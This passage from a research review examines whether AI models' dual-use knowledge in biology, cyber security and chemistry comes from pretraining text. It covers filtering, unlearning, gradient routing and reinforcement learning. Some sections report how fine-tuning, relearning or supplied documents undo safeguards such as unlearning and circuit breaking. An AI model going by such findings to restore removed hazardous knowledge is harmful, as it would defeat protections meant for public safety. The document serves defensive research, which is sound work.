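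They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on separate questions was best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples but was less accurate on the separate questions.

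A simple formula describes this well. If $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole fine-tuning set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

in percentage points. Suppose half of the examples are known facts and half are unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6% on the separate questions. Once it has also learned the unknown half, it should score about 36.4%. The model gains the new facts but gives more wrong answers about others, including some it used to get right.

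The effect is clearest in models that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on one category of fact at a time. A fact was "highly known" if the base model's most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if the model was right only when it sampled less probable answers.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test questions, stopped early | After 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, after 50 passes | Accuracy on unknown facts, after 50 passes |
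|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 3.2% |

The test questions covered different facts from the training examples, so learning one set of unknown facts barely helped the model with others. Fine-tuning on unknown facts also badly damaged its recall of facts it had known well. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), points to a possible cause, citing a finding that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

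Fine-tuning may be a better way to add facts than these results suggest. The model did eventually learn every fact it trained on, and its task was unusually hard because each fact came as a single question with a short answer. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models recall facts much better when they have seen them in varied wording.

Raghavendra and colleagues had more success with fuller text. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training cutoff. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist whose song topped a chart. They added the news to the base model and to a copy they had first fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

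| How the model got the news | Base model, direct | Base model, multi-step | Reasoning-trained model, direct | Reasoning-trained model, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Further training on plain text | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and full answers | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| News in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning mean little, because the models had trained on those questions. The multi-step questions were new, and fine-tuning raised the reasoning-trained model's score on them from 27% to 55%. With 100 questions, an increase that large is unlikely to be chance, so the model had learned at least some of the news well enough to use it. The smaller multi-step gains from training on plain text could be chance.

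The top row also calls for some caution, because training on older questions raised the direct score from 8% to 32% without adding any news. The model may have become better at guessing, or it may already have known about some of the events.

The hypothesis that fine-tuning only brings out what a model already knows reasonably describes how ordinary fine-tuning affects factual knowledge, but fine-tuning can also add facts. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Later training on text that states new facts can teach them more, but this is slow when the text is brief, and it can make them less reliable about what they already know.

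### What reinforcement learning brings out

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at answering factual questions, even though the training signal is a score rather than text.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) further trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary post-training. Each model answered every training question several times without reasoning first, and the training raised the probability of answers that a larger model marked correct. To make sure that any improvement came from better recall, they removed test questions about facts that were also in the training set.

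Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting scores. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of general knowledge questions. Fine-tuning the same model on correct answers left it at 29.5%. A 72-billion-parameter model also gained 15 points.

Since the models improved on facts they had not trained on, the knowledge must already have been in the original models in some form. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by sampling up to 256 answers per question from the original models. When they counted a question as solved if any answer was correct, most of the gap between the original and the newly trained models disappeared. Reinforcement learning had mainly turned answers that the model gave occasionally into answers that it gave first.

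Some of the improvement came on questions that the original model had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts. After training, the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly. This doesn't show that they had learned new facts, because a model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail all 128 about 28% of the time. The training may also have made the models better at guessing. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the original models scored only about 4% to 5%.

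This limit exists because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If a model has never learned an unusual name or number, it is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so there is nothing to reward. A model could learn a fact by guessing when there are only a few options, but it couldn't learn much of a laboratory protocol this way.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about reasoning since 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning remain limited to what their base models can already do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small maths model solved 29 problems after training that it had first got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training in the same study did produce a modest real gain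 in reasoning, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a better choice of training problems can get past the base model's limit. Even if that is right, a new way of reasoning is a skill that may help a model infer facts, but it doesn't supply facts that the model has to read somewhere.

A rise in scores after post-training does not prove that post-training added the knowledge, because it could instead have made existing knowledge easier to recall. Yang and colleagues' results show that this effect can be large, so tests of base models may underestimate what the models know.

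### Can teaching and elicitation be told apart?

Sampling many answers is one way to find out whether a model already had some knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose another, which measures in bits how much a model takes in from its fine-tuning data. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer. They then subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples:

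$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on the answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end with 1 bit after 1,000 examples, so their scores before and after training are the same. The first model's loss falls to 1 bit after only ten examples, so the model has taken in at most about 20 bits. It probably had the ability already and needed only a hint. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so that model has taken in about 1,000 bits and has probably learned something new.

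So far this is a theory with simple worked cases, and it handles isolated facts poorly. Donoway and colleagues show that a model that memorises random answers gets a value near zero, because those answers don't help with new examples. The same is true of unrelated facts, since learning one person's birthplace doesn't help the model predict another's. Anything that matters only for rare questions also adds little to the total. Post-training could therefore teach a model a few hazardous facts and the value could still be low.

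The type of training is also not enough to tell whether post-training added knowledge or brought it out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what is already there. For facts, it matters most whether the training text contains them.

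### How new text gets in

Facts can enter a model in several ways after the main pretraining stage. The most obvious is through the specialist documents used in midtraining, which developers would miss if they filtered only the main pretraining data.

Another source is text written by a more knowledgeable model. Developers often have a large model write answers and train a smaller one on them, a process called distillation. If the large model learned from unfiltered text, its answers may contain facts that a filter removed from the smaller model's corpus. Developers could also train on answers that a model writes from documents it looks up, and these might contain facts that neither model learned in pretraining. The news experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues is a small example of what training on such answers can do, because its fine-tuning answers restated each event.

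In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied what a student model learns when its teacher does not show some of its abilities. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model only on English. They then trained two students, the bilingual model itself and a new model with random parameters, to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages.

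Both students learned to make almost the same predictions as their teacher, so neither seemed to know Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained them on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual relearned the language quickly, while the new student was about as slow as the model that had never trained on Korean. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

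Developers who want to remove knowledge from a model seldom have a teacher trained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had learned the subject and then undergone unlearning. The new students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had worked less well on their teachers. One such teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

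The students learned from the teacher's outputs, not from whatever remained hidden in its parameters. The new students learned English from their teachers' predictions alone, which implies that a teacher can pass on what does appear in its outputs.

It is less clear how far this applies to hazardous facts. The models were small, and the subjects were a language and arithmetic. The students also matched the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which contain more information than written answers. Lee and colleagues also tested Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, on WMDP, but they did not use a new student. They scaled down an unlearned model's parameters by a quarter, then trained the weakened model to recover the original's outputs. This made the biology and cyber security knowledge harder to bring back, but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points. Because the weakened model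 kept so much of the original, the test doesn't show whether hazardous knowledge would pass from a teacher to a new student.

A teacher model that refuses questions about weapons also differs from one that has been through unlearning, because its answers to ordinary virology questions might still contain dual-use facts. Its refusals would teach a student model little about weapons, but a developer can't assume from them that the student lacks knowledge of the subject.

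### What this means for hazardous knowledge

If dual-use facts behave like other facts, ordinary post-training should mostly bring out what a model learned from the pretraining corpus. The biology results of O'Brien and colleagues fit this. Training a filtered model on general multiple-choice questions barely raised its score, and training it on relevant papers raised the score but didn't fully close the gap with an unfiltered model. Later training can therefore add hazardous knowledge, but only from text that contains it, and a modest amount of such text is unlikely to replace everything a filter removed.

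None of the filtering experiments measured a filtered model's dual-use knowledge again after the full post-training of a commercial assistant. The studies on new facts used trivia and news, and those on reinforcement learning used general knowledge. Reinforcement learning on scientific tasks, as in some recent chemistry models, could also improve skills that a test of facts would miss.

Much of the material for a direct test is already public. The *Deep Ignorance* models are available with and without filtering, and the Allen Institute for AI has released the post-training data for Olmo 3. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training and compare their cloze scores before and after. If post-training only elicits knowledge, the unfiltered models should improve while the filtered ones stay near chance. If both improve, the post-training data probably contains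 some of the missing facts.

This experiment would be most useful if it also varied the source of the answers. Answers from a large unfiltered model are probably the most likely way for dual-use facts to get back into a filtered one, because they can state the facts clearly and in many different wordings, which is how models learn facts best. A filter that ran only on the pretraining corpus would not have checked these answers.

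## Is the answer the same for chemistry and cyber security as for biology?

Most experiments that remove text before training have removed text about biology or medicine. Anthropic's researchers also filtered text about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not report separate scores for each subject. There is therefore much less evidence that hazardous knowledge comes from the pretraining corpus in chemistry and cyber security.

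### How the subjects differ

Removal should work best when few documents contain the hazardous part of a subject and that part overlaps little with ordinary text. Biology meets both conditions fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, and even their broadest hardly changed the model's general scores.

Cyber security overlaps much more with ordinary text than biology does. The same description of a software flaw helps people repair it or exploit it. Understanding it takes some knowledge of programming, networks and operating systems, which appears throughout manuals, forums and code repositories. A developer could remove accounts of attacks, but removing ordinary code would make the model much less useful to most of its users.

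Security text can also be hard to recognise. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, which covers how researchers at Cisco collected such text for a specialist model. A list of about 800 keywords caught most of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones, so the researchers trained a classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.92. They decided against starting from FineWeb, a public web corpus, because its language filter would have thrown out descriptions of vulnerabilities. The filter doesn't recognise these as English because they mix code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some general corpora may therefore lack part of the security text on the web, although nobody removed it for safety.

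Facts about particular chemical weapons probably appear in few documents, but the reactions and laboratory methods used to make them are also used in ordinary chemistry. A filter could therefore remove information about a given compound far more easily than the general chemistry needed to make it.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

When documents mix hazardous and ordinary material, gradient routing is an alternative to filtering. The model trains on everything, but what it learns from hazardous text goes mainly into parameters that the developer can later delete.

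Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Biology articles could change only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the non-biology articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The whole model trained on the remaining articles as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

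They compared the result with two filters. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter made the model worse at predicting biology than the weak one did, so articles on neighbouring sciences must teach a model some biology. But it also removed more of the model's knowledge of those sciences. Deleting the reserved parameters reduced the model's knowledge of biology more than either filter did, and harmed its knowledge of the neighbouring sciences less than the strict filter did. This method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general topics.

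The removal also held up in a relearning test. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model, the same as after strict filtering. Models needed 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations.

Shilov and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia experiment with articles on the military and warfare, treating history, biography and transport as the neighbouring subjects, and found much the same pattern. This is one of the few removal results from outside the natural sciences, and it gives some reason to think that the method doesn't depend on anything specific to biology.

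Gradient routing may be particularly useful for subjects that are hard to label. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than 1 million tokens of it. Once those parameters had specialised in Spanish, they seem to have absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text as well.

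### GRAM: four subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio developed the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic. The researchers gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that is rare in public code and stood in for a specialised codebase.

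Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains a large block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and puts a small block beside it for each subject, about a tenth as wide. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer's blocks, their combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

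Training works on one batch of text at a time, and the label on the batch determines which parameters change:

- On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from its errors. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too. This gets the core used to working with or without a module.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the errors, but the core learns from only about half of the batches and stays frozen for the rest. The other three modules are off.
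- The other specialist subjects work in the same way, each with its own module.

After training, the developer deletes the modules for any subjects the model shouldn't know about. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

Letting the core learn from some of the specialist text is a compromise. In a trial on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from it. Removal was most effective when the core never learned from the specialist topics, but the model was then somewhat worse at everything else. Always letting the core learn from them made the model better overall, but it kept much more of the removed topics.

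The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general text consisted of 16 billion tokens from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Each specialist subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The virology text came from biomedical papers, and the cyber security text came from papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems.

### Results by subject

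Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on all the text. A ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

On average over five configurations, the removed subjects scored 0.54 with GRAM and 0.53 with models trained on filtered data. General text scored 0.96 and 0.99. Roland and colleagues also give scores for the separate subjects:

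| Module | All four modules on | Module removed |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.95 | about 0.69 |
| Cyber security | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Lisp | 0.84 | 0.07 |

The 0.69 for virology is an estimate, chosen so that the four scores in that column average 0.54. The other three scores come from a model with only its virology module on. The estimate assumes that a subject's score doesn't depend much on which other modules are on, which was true of the children's stories.

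The results for cyber security, nuclear physics and virology are fairly similar, although the loss was smallest for cyber security. This is the best direct evidence that removal works in much the same way outside biology.

The Lisp score is very different, probably because a Lisp file consists almost entirely of Lisp and the rest of the corpus contained hardly any. A paper on computer security consists mostly of academic English, which the model can learn elsewhere. In the single sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, removing a module made specialist terms harder to predict but barely affected predictions of the other words. Even a large loss of specialist knowledge can therefore look small when averaged over a whole paper. The Lisp score doesn't mean that programming knowledge in general is easy to remove.

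The children's stories show a similar effect of overlap. With filtering, stories about aliens scored 0.69 and stories about bygone eras scored 0.90, presumably because stories on other topics contain kings and castles more often than spaceships. GRAM's scores were almost identical to filtering's.

Even so, a ratio of 0.69 or 0.76 is a modest loss. It corresponds to a slowdown of less than 1.5 times, whereas Rathi and Radford's document filter slowed their largest model's learning of medicine about 30-fold. The two measures differ somewhat, but the gap is probably mainly because Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source. An educational web page about viruses or computer security counted as general text, so both the GRAM models and the filtered models still trained on it. The experiment therefore measures what specialist papers add to a model that still trains on other text about the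 subject.

Specialist texts seem to add about the same amount whenever the model reads them. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text alone, then taught it each subject through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The specialist subjects averaged 0.98 with the matching adapter on and 0.51 without it.

In another test, with half of the labels missing, a 400-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as general. This difference could matter a great deal for cyber security, where labels are likely to be poor. But the missing labels were chosen at random, unlike a real classifier's mistakes.

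### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, keeping the specialist text at 1% of the general text. The scores below are averages for cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, the three subjects removed from the models, which kept virology. The last two columns give the scores after a relearning test with about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject.

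| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

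Before relearning, GRAM stays within 0.04 of filtering. With both methods, the removed subjects fall further behind as the models grow. Rathi and Radford found this trend for medicine, and these results extend it to other subjects.

Lisp could account for much of the fall among the smaller models, but not for all of it among the larger ones. Between 800 million and 5 billion parameters, GRAM's average fell by 0.074, or 0.22 summed across the three subjects. Lisp could account for at most 0.07 of that, so cyber security and nuclear physics together must account for at least 0.15. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, so this is suggestive at best.

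The improvement in the relearning columns comes partly from the design of the test. The test's half a million tokens equal about a fifth of the specialist text per subject at 50 million parameters, but only 0.2% at 5 billion. The ratios are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size, as Roland and colleagues point out. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

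All of these scores measure next-token prediction. Roland and colleagues didn't ask the models questions about viruses or vulnerabilities, and they don't know how post-training would affect the separation between modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

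### Adding security text to a finished base model

For cyber security, the best results on actual questions come from adding text to the training data. Kassianik and colleagues trained Meta's general base model Llama 3.1 8B on a further 5.1 billion tokens of security text. They compared the new model, Foundation-Sec-8B, with the original and several others on CTIBench, CyberMetric and SecBench. The first part of CTIBench consists of multiple-choice questions about threats and security standards. In the second part, the model must match a reported vulnerability to the type of weakness that caused it. CyberMetric and SecBench are broader multiple-choice tests.

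| Model | CTIBench questions | CTIBench matching | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 63.0% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2% | 72.0% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Primus-Seed-8B | 66.0% | 62.2% | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B | 62.9% | 63.1% | 84.6% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8% | 70.9% | 91.8% | 83.2% |

The added text raised the matching score by nine points and the score on CTIBench's questions by four, but it made no difference on CyberMetric and slightly lowered the score on SecBench. The score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, also fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. Some of the large gain on matching may come from the model having seen the answers in training, because the researchers deliberately retained pages from the public database of vulnerabilities and the test uses records of the same kind.

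Other researchers built Primus by training the same Llama model on a smaller security corpus. It made a similar gain on CTIBench's questions but none on the matching task. The gains seem to depend on what the added text covers, as one would expect if the models were learning particular facts.

WhiteRabbitNeo's developers tuned it for offensive security and left out the usual refusals, yet it scores within a point of the original Llama model on every test. This fits the view that post-training can make a model more likely to help an attacker without teaching it much new.

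The knowledge Foundation-Sec-8B gained also seems to survive post-training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat version that beats Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the matching test.

Adding security text to a model's training shows that documents can supply security knowledge, but not that the original model got its knowledge from similar documents. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which had no special security training, beat Foundation-Sec-8B on three of the four tests. This is some indirect evidence that general corpora already contain a good deal of security knowledge. The larger model may have learned rarer facts from general text, as larger models tend to, or it may reason better, which SecBench also tests.

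### Knowing about a flaw and carrying out an attack

Kassianik and colleagues chose these tests to measure knowledge, and did not design their model for coding. A model could do well on all four tests and still be unable to break into any system. In a long operation, a model has to explore an unfamiliar system, write and run code, notice when something has failed and try another approach.

These abilities are closer to ordinary programming than to knowledge of particular vulnerabilities. A model could learn them from code that no security filter would remove, and from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It might then find a flaw by reading a program, even if it had never read about that kind of flaw. The results from GRAM and Foundation-Sec-8B are therefore evidence of what models know about cyber security, but they provide almost no evidence of how well models could conduct an attack.

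### Chemistry and the case of ether0

Chemistry has the least evidence of the three. WMDP includes a chemistry part, but none of the filtering experiments reports a separate score for it. GRAM had no chemistry module. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed chemistry articles, but its purpose was to remove biology, and they averaged its effect on chemistry with its effects on medicine and the environment.

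The most awkward case for the claim is ether0, a 24-billion-parameter chemistry model from FutureHouse. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) started from Mistral-Small, a general model that had already been post-trained, and did no further pretraining on chemistry. They trained it mainly by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems, such as predicting a reaction's product or changing a molecule to make it more soluble. They report that ether0 beat leading general models, specialist chemistry models and human experts at designing molecules.

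The training had four stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-Small on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They kept examples with wrong answers because they wanted to teach a style of working and R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialist models on different groups of tasks, fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' correct answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

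On the face of it, post-training gave the model abilities that its pretraining corpus had not. But the way the training works suggests that ether0 also relied on what Mistral-Small already knew. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, which is usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

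$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the answers in the group are all wrong or all right, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns essentially nothing from the problem. Narayanan and colleagues found that such groups could make up 90% of a batch, and they had to favour problems that the model solved only some of the time. A model that knew no chemistry and couldn't read the text notation for molecules would have very little to build on.

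Most of the problems also train a skill. They ask for a molecule or a reaction that meets certain conditions, and a program checks the answer. About 16,000 problems, or 2.5%, are multiple-choice questions about measured properties such as smell or whether a compound enters the brain. The model could have learned some of these results from the rewards alone, because it had so few options to guess among. But most of what ether0 learned is probably better described as skill.

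The claim about knowledge therefore still holds, but it matters less for chemistry. If the main danger is that a model could design a harmful molecule or plan how to make one, filtering the pretraining text might leave much of that danger in place, and WMDP's questions might not detect it. A developer could still screen the problems used for reinforcement learning, since they too are training data.

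A direct test would apply ether0's post-training to a model pretrained without chemistry. If that model did nearly as well as ether0, the pretraining corpus would matter much less for chemistry than it seems to for biology. If it hardly improved, ether0 would be another case of post-training building on knowledge from pretraining.

Taken together, the evidence supports different levels of confidence that the knowledge in each subject comes mainly from pretraining text:

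| Subject | Evidence from removing text | Evidence from adding text or problems | Overlap with harmless text | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | Strong: several groups filtered the text, and some tested the models on questions | Proxy papers raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models | Moderate, with ordinary biology and medicine | Fairly high for facts |
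| Cyber security | Limited: Roland and colleagues removed specialist papers and measured only prediction | Kassianik and colleagues raised scores on two of four tests | High, with ordinary code and computing | Moderate for facts, low for carrying out attacks |
| Chemistry | Very limited: no separate scores | Narayanan and colleagues improved molecular design through reinforcement learning | High, with general chemistry | Low to moderate for facts, low for design |
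| Nuclear physics | Limited: Roland and colleagues removed specialist papers and measured only prediction | LoRA adapters restored prediction, on average over four subjects | Probably moderate, with general physics | Low to moderate for facts |

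## Can a model supply for itself what its corpus left out?

Most filtering experiments test what a model can answer from its parameters alone. In practice, people can also give a model documents or a search tool and let it reason at length. It might then make up for a gap in its corpus by reading the missing text, piecing the facts together from traces in harmless documents, or working them out from general science.

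### Reading the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use text on the removed subject when it appeared in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP team's proxy papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then took the test with and without the abstracts.

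The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of the target subject, stopped filtered models from using the abstract even though it contained the answer. But fine-tuning removed this protection, and no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

Because the questions were trivial to answer from the abstract, the test shows only that a filtered model can find a stated fact in a short passage. Following a full paper or adapting its methods takes background knowledge, some of which a broad filter also removes. The test also made the task easier by giving the model the right passage, which a model with a search tool would have to find.

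O'Brien and colleagues reply that when the information is easy to search for, the model probably adds little, because a person could use the search tool directly. This is convincing for the questions in their test, since a non-expert who has the abstract can answer them without a model.

This argument is less convincing for a longer project. A person has to know what to search for, recognise the right paper, understand it and decide between sources that disagree. A model with good general knowledge of science could help with all of this, even if it had to look up every hazardous detail.

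In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They trained it to use a web browser because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. Even with the browser and extra training on biology, the model fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

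These results compare models with each other, while the reply from O'Brien and colleagues is about people. A proper test would give one group of people a search engine and another group a search engine plus a filtered model, then compare their results on a harmless stand-in task. O'Brien and colleagues ran no such trial. Their reply is plausible for isolated facts but untested for anything longer.

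The same ability can be useful when a company hosts the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give only vetted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. Scientists could then use the filtered model for legitimate work on the removed subject.

### Piecing it together from traces

A filter may miss a fact stated outright in a document about something else, much as one missed the French phrases that GPT-2 learned from. It may also leave in documents that together imply the fact without ever stating it, in which case the model would have to infer it.

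Information that a filtered model learned from leftover text is easy to mistake for inference, so leftover text is the first explanation to check when the model's answers contain something unexpected. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents that contained anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering. Later text can get in through documents with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

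Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied inference on its own in *Connecting the Dots* by writing training data that never stated the fact they tested. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction of "City 50337" from various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements together implied that the city was Paris, but no single one identified it.

The researchers trained ten models this way, each on five hidden cities with about 5,000 statements per city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to choose a typical food from the hidden city's country over foods from neighbouring countries, putting an average of 57% probability on the right one. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the training statements.

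Three exact distances are generally enough to fix a point on the globe, so the models had far more evidence than the problem strictly required. Another experiment tested whether models could add up very weak evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of coin flips and checked whether they had learned how biased the coin was. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the average flip favours the correct bias over a bias of 70% by only

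$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.04 \text{ bits}$$

The researchers calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but the researchers could use the models' probabilities to identify which coin each had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

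The ability was unreliable, however. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions could write definitions for most of them, but had trouble with the more complex ones. When a question required them to apply one inferred function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. They also did poorly when the training data didn't name the functions, though still better than the baseline. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, so the ability may improve with scale.

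Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex inferences. Both GPT models are now old, so that judgement may be out of date. Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they see later. It also cites Betley and colleagues' finding that a model can describe the behaviour it is being trained to display.

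Whether a model can infer a missing piece of hazardous science depends heavily on whether the harmless text contains enough information to determine it. An unnamed city can be identified from its distances to enough other cities. Ordinary virology, however, might rule out some answers to a specialist question and still leave several that are equally plausible, in which case the model could not infer which one is correct.

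The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are some evidence that a model can't supply what its corpus left out. These 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on a great deal of ordinary biology and still scored close to chance on the cloze test, so they didn't combine whatever traces the filter left into answers. But the cloze test doesn't let a model reason before answering, and a larger model might make more of the same traces.

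### Deriving it from general science

People worked out all existing dangerous technologies from mostly harmless knowledge. A model that knows the same general science and reasons well enough could presumably work them out again. A developer could prevent this by removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, but either would ruin the model for most other purposes.

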